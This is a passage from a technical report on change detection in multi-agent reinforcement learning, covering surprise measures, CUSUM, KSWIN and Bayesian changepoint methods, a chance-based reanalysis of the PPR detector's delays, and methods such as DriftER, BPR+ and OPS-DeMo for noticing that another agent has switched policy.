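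The measure has a serious weakness in the two-robot example because it can miss a passage closing. Suppose the robots always move together, have used A and B equally often, and have received a reward of exactly 10 for A and 6 for B. The reward identifies the passage they took, so the mutual information between choice and reward is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. When A closes, its reward drops to 0, which still identifies A. The estimate therefore stays at 0.69, and the surprise is zero. If the robots had always taken A, the mutual information would be zero both before and after the closure, so the surprise would again be zero.

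The measure does respond if the two passages swap rewards. After 100 old rounds and ten new ones in each passage, each reward has occurred in both passages, so it no longer identifies which one was chosen. The estimate falls by 0.45, just past the lower limit of about −0.44 for ρ = 0.1. The measure is therefore sensitive to changes that weaken the relation between choice and outcome, but it can miss a change that leaves this relation equally strong while making the best choice a bad one.

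### Four hard cases

A permanently random signal shows the difference between measuring how rare an observation is and measuring how much the robot learns from it. If a display in the corridor shows a random number from 1 to 1,000 in every round, the Shannon surprise is 6.9 nats each time, however long the robot watches. Bayesian surprise falls to zero once the robot knows that the numbers are random, while prediction error stays at the level of the noise. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. They also discuss residual information surprise, which is the surprise of the actual outcome minus that of the most likely one. It is zero for the display, but they object that computing it requires an all-knowing source to supply the probability of the most likely outcome.

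A rare event that the agent expects is harder to handle, because it may also be the start of something new. The cleaning crew closes A at random for one round in a thousand. Suppose the robot gives a permanent closure a prior probability of one in 100,000. The first closed round has a Shannon surprise of 6.9 but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.06, since the crew is a much more likely explanation. If A is closed again in the next round, Shannon surprise falls to 4.5, but Bayesian surprise jumps to 3.9 because the robot's belief in a permanent closure rises from about 1% to 91%. Bayesian surprise works well in this case, as long as the robot knows how often the crew comes.

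That strength becomes a weakness when the model is overconfident. If the robot in the three-failure example had started with a one-in-a-billion belief in closure, it would need seven failures to consider closure more likely than not. During the first few, Bayesian surprise would be almost zero, while Shannon surprise would stay near 3.0. If the robot had ruled closure out altogether, Bayesian surprise would always be zero. Wang and colleagues describe how accumulated data make a Bayesian agent "stubborn" in this way. One remedy, confidence-corrected surprise, compares the agent's current belief with the belief that an agent with no prior opinion would form from the latest observation alone. After a single failure, an agent with no prior opinion would put the probability of closure at 95%. The robot that started at one in a billion would register a surprise of about 3.0, because its own belief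 is so far from 95%.

Overconfidence can inflate Shannon surprise, because a model that gives almost no probability to anything but its best guess produces enormous scores for small deviations. In several of Wang and colleagues' last-digit tests, Shannon surprise summed over many observations went to infinity.

The fourth case is a teammate who is still learning. Suppose robot 1 expects robot 2 to take A 99% of the time, and robot 2 suddenly starts choosing at random. Robot 1's average Shannon surprise is then about 2.3 nats a round until it revises its model. If robot 2 drifts there gradually and robot 1's model keeps up, the average never rises above about 0.69. A partner that had always chosen at random would give the same figure, so Shannon surprise alone can't distinguish a partner who is changing from one who is merely unpredictable.

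Measures of learning do better here, but only if the learner manages its own step size. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 signals for guiding an agent that chooses which of several numbers to observe and predict. Some numbers are noisy, some drift, some are constant, and their behaviour can change without notice. Each predictor moves its estimate by the step size times the prediction error. If the step size is constant, the movement is always proportional to the error, so noise keeps looking like learning. Signals based on the amount of learning, such as Bayesian surprise or the change in an estimate, worked well when each predictor was "introspective", raising its step size when it could make progress and lowering it when it couldn't. A learning teammate resembles a drifting number, so an introspective predictor would rightly keep registering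 surprise. Robot 1 would still have to decide whether this was ordinary drift or an unexpected switch.

### Surprise as evidence of change

An improbable observation is evidence of change only if a change would make it more probable. Bayes Factor surprise builds this comparison into the measure:

S = p(y | fresh prior) / p(y | current belief)

The fresh prior is what the agent would believe if it knew only that the environment had just changed. For the random display, each number has probability one in a thousand under both the fresh prior and the current belief, so the ratio is 1 and a new number is no evidence of change. Now suppose a robot is practically certain that A is open, but after a change would consider open and closed equally likely. A failure has probability 0.525 under the fresh prior and 0.05 under the current belief, so the ratio is 10.5.

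Modirshanechi and colleagues show how this ratio determines the correct update for an agent that expects abrupt changes. If a change happens in any given round with probability p, the agent computes

m = p / (1 − p) and γ = m · S / (1 + m · S)

It then mixes its old belief and the fresh prior, both updated with the new observation, using weights 1 − γ and γ respectively. The weight γ is exactly the probability that a change has just occurred. For the robot, p = 1% and S = 10.5 give γ ≈ 0.10, so one failure moves its belief about a tenth of the way towards what it would be if the robot had started again from the fresh prior.

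If the agent includes possible changes in its predictions, an observation that would be likely after a change becomes more probable overall and so has lower Shannon surprise, even though it is stronger evidence of a change. Shannon surprise and the Bayes Factor rank observations in the same order when the fresh prior makes every observation equally likely, so the Bayes Factor has an advantage only if the agent has some idea of what a changed environment would look like. The Bayes Factor also assumes that the environment stays constant between changes and that each change draws a new state independently of the old one. Both assumptions fail for a teammate who learns a little in every round.

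Samin, Walton and Bencomo (2025), in *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt*, apply the same idea to a simulated network that keeps copies of data on several servers. The system switches between two layouts, one that uses few links and one with spare links for reliability. It starts with beliefs about how each layout will affect cost, speed and reliability, but a link failure can make these beliefs wrong. Surprise sets the weight γ with which the system returns to its initial beliefs. However, Samin and colleagues also put other surprise measures into the formula for γ, and with those measures γ is no longer the probability of a change. Experts also have to choose p, and one value may not suit every scenario. Even with a well-chosen measure, an agent needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm.

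### Surprise as something to minimise

Some researchers train agents to avoid surprise, on the idea that predictable situations are safer. The main multi-agent example dates from the NeurIPS conference of 2022, where Suri, Shi and colleagues, in *Surprise Minimizing Multi-Agent Learning with Energy-based Models*, presented EMIX, an addition to the team method QMIX. During training, an extra neural network takes in the state of the environment, the team's joint action and the standard deviation of each agent's observations. It gives each agent a a score Vₐ, which the paper calls its surprise value. The method combines the scores into one number for the team:

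log Σ exp(Vₐ)

EMIX combines the agents' surprise scores using a soft version of the maximum, so an agent with a high score dominates the total. It computes this total for the current state and the next one, multiplies the difference by a small constant β (0.01 worked best), and adds the result to the error that trains the team's value estimates. The name "energy-based" comes from physics, where a similar formula relates the energies of configurations to their probabilities.

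The network learns Vₐ through the same error as the value estimates. No term in the training objective ties Vₐ to the probability of an observation or to a change in belief, so despite its name, it isn't a Shannon or Bayesian surprise. Suri and colleagues call the added term a penalty, but in the formula as written, it raises the value target when the combined score goes up.

The experiments compared EMIX with plain QMIX and with QMIX plus SMiRL, an earlier surprise-minimising method for single agents. The table gives some of the results.

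| Task | QMIX | QMIX with SMiRL | EMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 3 against 4 (success) | 96.0% | 0.2% | 97.2% |
| StarCraft II, 10 against 11 (success) | 70.4% | 77.9% | 75.4% |
| StarCraft II, 5 against 6 (success) | 34.4% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Predator–prey, "punish" version (return) | 14.3 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Predator–prey, hard version (return) | 8.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 |

EMIX beat plain QMIX by between 1 and 5 percentage points in all six battles of the main comparison. In three of them, the gain was about equal to or smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain in the "punish" task was larger, but a version without the soft maximum already reached 20.3. In a battle on a bridge against 27 fast attackers, the EMIX team learned to take cover in the corners first, while the QMIX team walked straight to the middle.

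These results cover difficult situations under fixed rules. The opponents move quickly and unpredictably, but none of the experiments changed the rules or an opponent's policy partway through and measured how long the team took to notice. It is unknown whether training against surprise would help a team notice such changes, and there are reasons to expect that it could either help or hurt.

An agent that prefers predictable surroundings could notice changes in them sooner. Suppose a robot uses a passage that gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability while open, and always 0 once closed. Each zero only doubles the odds that the passage has closed, so a robot that starts with a 1% probability of closure needs seven zeros in a row before closure becomes the more likely explanation. If the open passage always gives 10, a single zero is enough.

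But the same preference keeps agents away from changes elsewhere. If A reopens after the robots have settled on B, they can discover this only by making an unusual and probably disappointing trip to A, which training against surprise discourages. SMiRL's drop from 96% to 0.2% in one battle suggests that avoiding surprise can also conflict with the task itself, although the paper does not establish the cause. EMIX's surprise network needs the state of the whole environment and every agent's action, so after training the agents would have no surprise score to help them detect changes.

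### Surprise as a reward for exploring

Other methods instead give an agent a bonus for surprise, so that it explores when the task itself rarely gives a reward. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses the risk of using Shannon surprise for this. Random transitions remain surprising even when the agent's model is perfect, so the bonus draws the agent to the noisiest places. The paper argues that this may matter little in practice, because the agent should find the task's real rewards long before its model is perfect. It also proposes a bonus based on comparing the current model with an earlier version. This bonus fades as the model stops improving, and the paper relates it to Bayesian surprise.

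The difference matters for an agent that may meet a change late in its life. A robot with a Shannon bonus would keep returning to a passage with random rewards. A bonus for improvement would fade there and return after a change, since the model would have something to learn again. But it would return only in places the robot still visited.

With several agents, exploration can also disturb coordination. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails*, a preliminary workshop paper from 2025, studied pairs of agents in small grid worlds with switches and doors. Both agents had to be in the right places at the same time to make progress, and they received the task's reward only after completing the whole sequence. Each agent also got a bonus for novelty, a simpler measure related to surprise that depends on how often the agent has visited a place. The lifelong version of the bonus shrinks with the square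 root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of its first value.

The paper's name for the resulting problem is "coordination de-synchronisation". To search for the second meeting point, the agents have to pass the first one repeatedly. This uses up the bonus for going there, so they lose the incentive to meet there, even though all further progress requires going through it. In a maze with a single meeting point, the lifelong bonus worked about as well as the alternatives. With two meeting points, it was only slightly worse when the layout required little backtracking, but performance fell markedly in two layouts that required more. Agents did well in all of these layouts when they received the bonus only for their first visit to a place in each episode and the bonus still shrank over their lifetime.

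That remedy doesn't fit the explanation perfectly, because for the same history of visits the combined bonus is never larger than the lifelong one and so can't restore the lost incentive. It may instead help by removing the reward for wandering back and forth within an episode. The paper presents its theory as unfinished, and its experiments used only two agents, which shared their novelty scores.

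A bonus that depends on the time since an agent's last visit could have a similar problem after an unannounced improvement. Suppose both robots have settled on B, and each returns to A 100 rounds after its own last visit. If they last visited A in the same round, they return together and discover that it has reopened. If robot 1 made an extra visit alone in round 40, it returns in rounds 140, 240 and 340 while robot 2 returns in rounds 100, 200 and 300, so both keep exploring but never meet in A.

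## Turning surprise into an alarm

However an agent measures surprise, it needs a rule for deciding when its surprises indicate a change, and this decision is called an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from the change point to the first alarm after it. A more cautious rule raises fewer false alarms but lengthens the delay.

Suppose a robot gets through a passage 90% of the time, until a change cuts this to 50%. If every failure raises an alarm, the robot detects the change after two steps on average, but before the change it also raises a false alarm about every ten steps. Requiring four failures in a row reduces false alarms to one in about 11,000 steps but increases the average delay to 30 steps. This rule can still miss strong evidence of a change. For example, three failures, one success and three more failures would not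 raise an alarm, although that sequence is almost 9,000 times as likely at a 50% success rate as at 90%.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar loss of information in the Shewhart chart, an early tool of industrial quality control that tests only the latest observation or batch. The chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. If the robot can wait a few steps, it does better to accumulate evidence over those steps.

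### Adding up the evidence

The standard way to accumulate evidence is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It compares the probability of each observation x before the change, f₀(x), with its probability afterwards, f₁(x):

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

This is the observation's Shannon surprise under the old probabilities minus its surprise under the new ones. CUSUM adds these values to a running total W, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

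W ← max(0, W + ℓ(x))

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. For the robot, a failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and a success subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Before the change, these steps average −0.37, so W stays close to zero. After the change, W rises by an average of 0.51 per step. Because W cannot fall below zero, a long run of successes can't build up a negative total that later failures would first have to cancel. A plain average over 1,000 earlier visits has this problem.

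To allow one false alarm per T steps on average, it is enough to set b = ln T. With T = 10,000, b is 9.21. Six failures in a row would cross this threshold, and the seven-step sequence above would bring W to 9.07, so one more failure would raise the alarm. The average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln T / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which equals the average gain in W per step after the change. Here D = 0.5 · 1.61 − 0.5 · 0.59 ≈ 0.51, so the delay is about 9.21 / 0.51, or 18 steps. The approximation becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer, and in that limit no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay.

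| Change in success rate | D (nats per step) | Delay at T = 1,000 | Delay at T = 10,000 | Delay at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 0.51 | 14 | 18 | 27 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 207 | 311 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but the smaller drop in success takes more than eleven times as long to detect as the larger one. If passage A always gave a reward of 10 and now gives 0, D is infinite and one round is enough to detect the change. If A reopens after both robots have settled on B, D is zero and the reopening can't be detected at any threshold.

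### What a detector must know beforehand

The 18-step delay assumes that the detector is set with the correct success rates before and after the change. If it is set for a drop from 90% to 50% but success falls only to 80%, W decreases by 0.15 a step on average, so the detector usually misses the change. The same happens for any new success rate above about 73%. A rise from 90% to 100% would never trigger an alarm.

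If the new distribution is unknown, the detector can test for a family of possible distributions. The generalised likelihood ratio method uses the member that best fits the recent data, and the mixture method averages over all of them. Both generally have to reprocess old observations at every step, so practical versions of the likelihood ratio method often limit how far back they go. Xie and colleagues also describe a simpler statistic, an exponentially weighted moving average of the observations, which doesn't require knowing the old or new distribution in advance.

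Window tests compare recent observations directly with older ones. KSWIN, which Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, developed for classifying streams of data, keeps the last n observations. It takes the newest r of them and draws another r at random from the rest. For each sample it computes the cumulative distribution, meaning the share of observations at or below each value, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two curves exceeds

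√(−ln α / r)

where α is the significance level, the approximate probability that a single test gives a false alarm. The user chooses only n, r and α. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN*, the manual page for one version of the test, calls α very sensitive and recommends keeping it below 0.01.

This convenience slows detection. For the robot whose success rate falls from 90% to 50%, the expected gap between the curves is 0.4. With α = 0.0001, the threshold is below 0.4 only if r is at least 58, so detection typically takes about 58 steps, compared with 18 for CUSUM. The test also assumes that observations are independent. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that repeated testing still produces some false signals. They consider these harmless because their classifier improves whenever it refits to recent data, but two robots that abandon a working convention after a false alarm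 may not improve.

Bayesian online detection instead maintains a probability for every possible "run length", the number of steps since the last change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, motivate it with a robot whose surroundings may have changed abruptly, such as by a door closing. For each run length, the method computes the probability of the new observation given only the data from that run, and multiplies the run length's probability by the result. To allow for a change, it then moves a share H of each run length's probability to a run length of zero, and the rest to a run length one step longer. H is the hazard, the probability of a change at that step. If changes come at random with an average gap of λ steps, H is 1/λ.

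Suppose the robot's current run contains 90 successes and 10 failures, and the robot considers every success rate equally likely at the start of a run. Four failures in a row have a probability of 1/5 if a new run began with the first failure, and about 1/4,800 if the old run continues. With λ = 250, a change at that point is then about four times as likely as no change. With λ = 100,000, it would take seven failures in a row before a change was more likely than no change.

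The method produces probabilities, so the user must still choose an alarm rule. A usable rule has to add up the probabilities of all short runs. The probability of a run length of exactly zero can't signal a change. With a constant hazard it is always 1/λ, whatever the robot observes, because evidence for a change only appears once the new run has some data. Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of the returns of a team that is still learning.

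| Method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| CUSUM | Old distribution, new distribution, threshold |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | Old distribution, family of possible new ones, threshold |
| KSWIN | Window length, sample size, significance level |
| Bayesian online detection | Typical gap between changes, model of the data, prior beliefs about its parameters, alarm rule |

### Watching transitions

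What a detector monitors affects D, and therefore the delay, as much as the choice of method does. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies CUSUM to transitions in a single-agent method called MBCD. For each set of conditions the agent has met, MBCD trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, along with a margin of error. It keeps a CUSUM total for each known set, measuring how much better that set's model explains recent transitions than the current model does. It keeps another total for conditions the agent has never met. Since no model of these exists yet, MBCD compares each observation with a hypothetical model that would predict it closely, and the user sets the smallest change worth detecting.

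The researchers tested MBCD on a simulated running robot, with sudden wind, joint faults and changes in target speed. They set the threshold at 100, which in theory allows one false alarm in about 10⁴³ steps, and the totals still crossed it within a few steps of a change. If that took five steps, each transition added about 20 nats of evidence, roughly 40 times as much as a step in the passage example. A transition contains many sensor readings, and a jammed joint can make many predictions wrong at once. In a harder test, conditions changed every 25 steps, and the agent's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that detected every change immediately.

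The theoretical false-alarm rate applies only if the models are correct, but MBCD has to learn its models. It therefore waits through a warm-up period in each new situation until its networks agree well enough. MBCD treated the windy conditions as the original ones. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind barely changed the robot's movements and one policy could handle both conditions, so there was little to gain from an alarm.

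With several learners, this sensitivity can be a drawback. A transition detector could raise an alarm when a teammate's policy changes through ordinary learning, even if the team's return is rising. Monitoring the teammate's actions separately would help distinguish this learning from an environment change.

Transitions also provide no evidence about places the agent avoids. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), a paper on repeated choices with uncertain rewards, attributes late detection to either too few observations or a detector that fails despite having enough. *DARLING* (2026) addresses the first cause. Its learner runs separate detectors on the rewards and transitions of each state and action, and interrupts its normal policy at regular intervals for a forced probe. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) likewise argues that passive monitoring can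 fail for lack of necessary information, which the agent must then intervene to obtain. The two robots would have to make such probes at the same time.

### Watching the agent's own behaviour

BADA, the behaviour-aware method of Liu and colleagues, looks for changes in how the agent itself acts. After each round of training, a neural network summarises the agent's recent sequences of states, actions and rewards as points in an abstract space. BADA measures how far these points have moved since the previous round using the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. To decide whether the distance is unusual, it pools the points from both rounds, shuffles them into two random groups and measures the distance between the groups. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if only a small fraction of the shuffled distances are as large as the original one. The user doesn't have to pick a distance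 threshold, but must still choose how small that fraction has to be.

The researchers compared detectors in four scenarios from a first-person shooting game, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. BADA scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.78, while a detector that compares long-term with short-term rewards scored 0.80, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.67. BADA did worst when the number of enemies was reduced, which affected the agent's behaviour less directly than a change in lighting did. The comparison doesn't show which detector was faster, because F1 does not measure delay.

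BADA's score also fell from 0.89 with two changes in a training run to 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy did not have time to settle between changes, so it was still behaving erratically when the next one came. A team in which every agent is still learning could have this problem all the time.

### Patterns of Past Rewards

Returns are the easiest signal to monitor because any learning system already computes them. But they provide evidence slowly, at only one number per episode, and that number mixes the effects of the environment, every agent's policy and chance. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested how well returns alone can reveal a change, using a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) that runs alongside training without altering it.

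Their speaker and listener trained for 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each with MADDPG, a method for centralized training with decentralized execution. At episode 20,000, the target moved in three runs and the landmarks changed colour in another three. Moving the target visibly lowered returns soon afterwards, while changing the colours barely affected them.

PPR processes the return R of each episode e in three stages. It first averages the last w = 8 returns to get a smoothed return M. It then computes a measure of variability,

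V(e) = β · [M(e) − M(e−1)]² + (1 − β) · V(e−1)

with β = 2/3, so that each new value keeps a third of the previous one. Finally, it applies KSWIN to the series of V, comparing the newest ten values with ten older ones from a window of 25, at α = 0.0002.

To find out what each stage contributes, the researchers also applied KSWIN directly to the smoothed returns and to the raw returns. They then varied w and β for the colour change. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the delay.

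| Change | Detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | PPR | 251 ± 196 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Target | KSWIN on smoothed returns | 104 ± 77 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Target | KSWIN on raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour | PPR | 262 ± 57 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Colour | KSWIN on smoothed returns | 52 ± 49 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
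| Colour | KSWIN on raw returns | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Colour | PPR with w = 5 | 674 ± 287 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Colour | PPR with w = 10 | 1,100 ± 697 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Colour | PPR with β = 0.5 | 142 ± 87 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Colour | PPR with β = 1 | No detection | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva see a trade-off between speed and stability in these results. In their view, using smoothed returns detects changes quickly but raises too many alarms, using raw returns raises few alarms but usually misses the change, and PPR is a usable compromise. They acknowledge that PPR's detection delay varies a lot between runs, especially when the target moves.

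Even with the compromise, an operator would have a difficult job. A PPR run produced roughly 20 to 23 alarms, at most one of which was the first correct detection. The average delay was about 250 episodes, or more than 6,000 steps of experience.

### Checking the delays against chance

A detector that raises alarms often will raise one soon after any given moment, whether or not anything has changed. The calculations below are from this report, not the study.

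On smoothed returns, KSWIN raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If alarms continued at that rate, the average wait after episode 20,000 would be about 67 episodes, which is close to the reported delays of 104 and 52. KSWIN may also need time to recover after each alarm. In *KSWIN (Kolmogorov-Smirnov WINdowing) for Change Detection*, the code of one published version, the detector keeps only its newest values after an alarm and must refill its window. With the study's settings, this rules out another alarm for 15 episodes. At the same overall rate, alarms would then be more evenly spaced, and the average wait from an arbitrary moment would be about 54 episodes, even closer to the reported delay of 52.

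The same check works for the other settings that raised alarms regularly. Xie and colleagues note that the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential for many detectors with a high threshold, so the time already waited doesn't affect the time still to wait. The last column below uses this approximation to give the probability that three waits for a false alarm would average no more than the reported delay.

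| Change and detector | Episodes per alarm before the change | Reported delay | Probability of so short a delay by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, PPR | 1,870 | 251 | 0.8% |
| Target, smoothed returns | 67 | 104 | 84% |
| Colour, PPR | 2,400 | 262 | 0.5% |
| Colour, smoothed returns | 67 | 52 | 41% |
| Colour, PPR with w = 5 | 940 | 674 | 37% |
| Colour, PPR with w = 10 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 16% |
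| Colour, PPR with β = 0.5 | 450 | 142 | 7% |

Only PPR at its final setting responded clearly faster than chance. The delays on smoothed returns are not evidence of detection, so calling that version the faster detector is misleading.

Alarms may come in bursts, which would change these figures because the same number of alarms would fall on fewer separate occasions, making the wait for the next one from an arbitrary moment longer. If alarms typically came in pairs, the probabilities for PPR's final setting would fall to about 0.1%. Those for smoothed returns would fall to 41% for the target and 11% for the colour, still consistent with chance. With bursts of three, the colour figure would be about 5%, and some of the other PPR settings would also look better than chance. The study reports only the number of alarms, not how strongly they clustered.

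The colour-change result calls for further caution because the researchers used the same three runs to choose PPR's final setting, w = 8. The delay was 262 episodes at that setting, compared with 674 at w = 5 and 1,100 at w = 10, so the much shorter delay may be partly luck. The runs with the moved target used other random seeds, so they are better evidence that PPR responds to a change.

Chance explains nearly all the alarms on raw returns. At the study's settings, KSWIN's threshold is 0.92. The gap between two samples of ten can only be a multiple of 0.1, so an alarm requires a gap of 1, with all ten new values above or all ten below every value in the older sample. If returns were independent and the older sample contained no repeats, this would happen by chance in about one test in 92,000. The six runs contained 240,000 episodes in total, so between two and three alarms would be expected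 without any change, and three occurred.

Smoothing breaks the independence that this calculation requires. Successive averages share seven of their eight returns, so the newest ten averages tend to lie close together and can easily separate from the older ones by chance. That probably explains most of the 300 alarms. The results for β fit this explanation. Lowering β to 0.5 makes successive values of V more alike, and alarms before the change rose from 8 to 44. Setting β to 1 removes the carry-over between values, and there were no alarms at all.

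The formulas also raise a question about what PPR detects. When the moving average advances by one episode, it gains the newest return and loses the one from eight episodes earlier, so

M(e) − M(e−1) = [R(e) − R(e−8)] / 8

After a sudden, lasting drop in returns, this difference is unusually large for only eight episodes. About 35 episodes after the change, the drop is almost undetectable in KSWIN's window. But the mean and standard deviation for the colour change imply that all three delays were at least about 180 episodes, so the initial drop can't have caused those alarms. They could reflect a lasting change in how widely returns varied, later shifts as the agents relearned their code, or chance.

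Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also trained matching teams without an environment change, to compare learning curves, and those runs allow a more direct test. Running each detector on them and measuring the time from episode 20,000 to the next alarm would show the delays that occur by chance, including the effect of any clustering of alarms.

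## Detecting that another agent has changed its policy

A partner's policy switch shows up only slowly in the team's return, but an agent that can see what another agent does has more direct evidence. It can learn a model of the other agent's policy, use it to predict the next action, and flag a change if its prediction errors stay high. A single error is weak evidence of a change, because a partner that takes passage A 95% of the time still takes B about once in 20 rounds. Much of this research is about competitive games and uses the term "opponent" for any other agent, but the methods work the same way for partners.

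### Counting wrong predictions

*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) introduced DriftER, an algorithm that starts without prepared policies. It learns a model of the opponent, computes the best policy against that model, and then records whether each of the model's predictions is right or wrong. DriftER uses the whole record to estimate the error rate and a 95% confidence interval around it.

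Prediction errors also occur when the opponent explores or makes a mistake, so DriftER tracks how the interval moves from one step to the next and treats a sustained rise as a switch. Suppose robot 1 has mispredicted robot 2 in 5 of 100 rounds, which puts the upper end of the interval at 11.2%. Another wrong prediction would raise it to 12.4%, while a correct one would lower it to 11.1%.

Checking whether the upper end of the interval is rising is faster than waiting for a long-run average to change. If robot 1 had mispredicted 50 of 1,000 rounds and then got every prediction wrong, its average error would take 56 more rounds to reach 10%, but the upper end of the interval would rise in each of those rounds.

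DriftER learns a new model of the opponent after each alarm, so it doesn't need a model of the new policy in advance. But the opponent must keep its policy long enough for DriftER to learn it. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects switches with high probability, and they report better results than earlier methods in repeated games and in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market.

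A detector that waits for prediction errors to rise can also miss a policy change that matters, because the error rate can fall after the change. Suppose robot 2 takes A in 45% of rounds. Robot 1's best prediction is "B", which is wrong 45% of the time, but its best choice is A, with an expected reward of 4.5 against 3.3 for B. If robot 2 now takes A in only 10% of rounds, robot 1's predictions are wrong only 10% of the time. But its expected reward from A has dropped to 1, so it should move to B, which has an expected reward of 5.4.

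### Beliefs over known opponents

An agent that has met several opponents before can recognise one of them faster than it can learn a new model. BPR+, which Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) presented in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, builds on Bayesian policy reuse, a method for recognising which known task an agent is facing. BPR+ stores a set of opponent strategies and a good response to each. It also stores how likely each reward r is when the agent uses policy π against strategy τ. After every round it updates its belief β in each strategy:

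β(τ) ← P(r | τ, π) · β(τ) / Σ P(r | τ′, π) · β(τ′)

The sum runs over all known strategies τ′. BPR+ also keeps every belief above a small positive value. Without this floor, the agent would revise its beliefs very slowly after a long stable period. Suppose robot 1 knows two kinds of partner, one that takes A 95% of the time and one that takes B 95% of the time. Each round in which the partner takes A multiplies the odds of the first kind by 19. After 20 such rounds, the partner would have to take B for 20 rounds to bring the odds back to even. If no belief can fall below 1%, two rounds in B are enough to make the second kind more likely.

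In one experiment, BPR+ played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The opponent used one of three strategies. Bully always defects, Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's previous move, and Pavlov cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. The opponent changed strategy halfway through 100 rounds, and BPR+ was given all three strategies but not the time of the switch. MDP-CL, an earlier method, was also given the strategies but explored at random until one of them matched its observations. The table gives the average reward per round.

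| Switch | Agent told of the switch | BPR+ | BPR+ without extra exploration | MDP-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Average of six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

BPR+ detected the switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully within three rounds, while MDP-CL needed more than 30 to reach the new best reward. The agent has to keep exploring to detect the reverse switch. The best response to Bully is to defect every time. If the opponent then changes to Tit-for-Tat, it copies those defections and behaves exactly like Bully, so the agent keeps receiving a reward of 1 per round when cooperation would bring 3.

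If the agent cooperates once, it gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the next round, and an agent that has gone back to defecting then gets 4, a reward it can never get against Bully. BPR+ explores more when recent rewards are low. This gained it about two-thirds of the possible improvement in this case, but lowered its reward by about 0.05 a round in the two switches to Bully. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues built a similar idea into another algorithm, R-max#, which pursues short-term reward but eventually explores the opponent's behaviour again.

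BPR+ can also learn to respond to a new strategy. If recent rewards have been improbable under every known strategy for several rounds (seven in the tests), it explores and learns a model of the new one. In one experiment, the opponent switched to Bully, a strategy new to BPR+, at round 100, and BPR+ finished learning a response at about round 160. When the opponent returned to Bully at round 300, BPR+ took about three rounds to select the right policy. The method assumes that the opponent doesn't switch again while BPR+ is learning. If the opponent did switch, the new model would mix two strategies and might fit neither.

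### Errors in observed actions

BPR+ detects policy changes from rewards. A later version for deep learning, DPN-BPR+, also uses the opponent's behaviour. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) object in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that both methods need regular reward data from separate episodes. In a long task that gives a reward only at the end, the other agent's actions may be the only timely evidence of a policy change.

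Everett and Roberts's Switching Agent Model (SAM), introduced in 2018, uses such evidence. It assumes that the other agent follows one policy until it switches to another, keeps a running total of its prediction errors, and infers a switch when the total crosses a threshold. According to Mridul and colleagues, SAM was designed for deterministic actions and doesn't specify how the total should decay or how the agent should choose its next response. It is therefore unclear what SAM should do if the new policy is unfamiliar.

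Their own method, OPS-DeMo, fills in both steps. It needs a bank of the policies the other agent might use and a trained response to each. When the other agent takes an action to which a policy gives probability p, the error for that policy is 1 − p. The method adds this error to the policy's running total R and subtracts a decay d:

R ← R + (1 − p) − d

R can't fall below zero or rise above the threshold. The decay lies between two expected errors. If the other agent follows the policy, the expected error is e₁ = Σ p(1 − p), summed over its possible actions. If it doesn't, the method assumes that it chooses among its n actions at random, which gives e₂ = (n − 1)/n. The decay is then

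d = α · e₁ + (1 − α) · e₂

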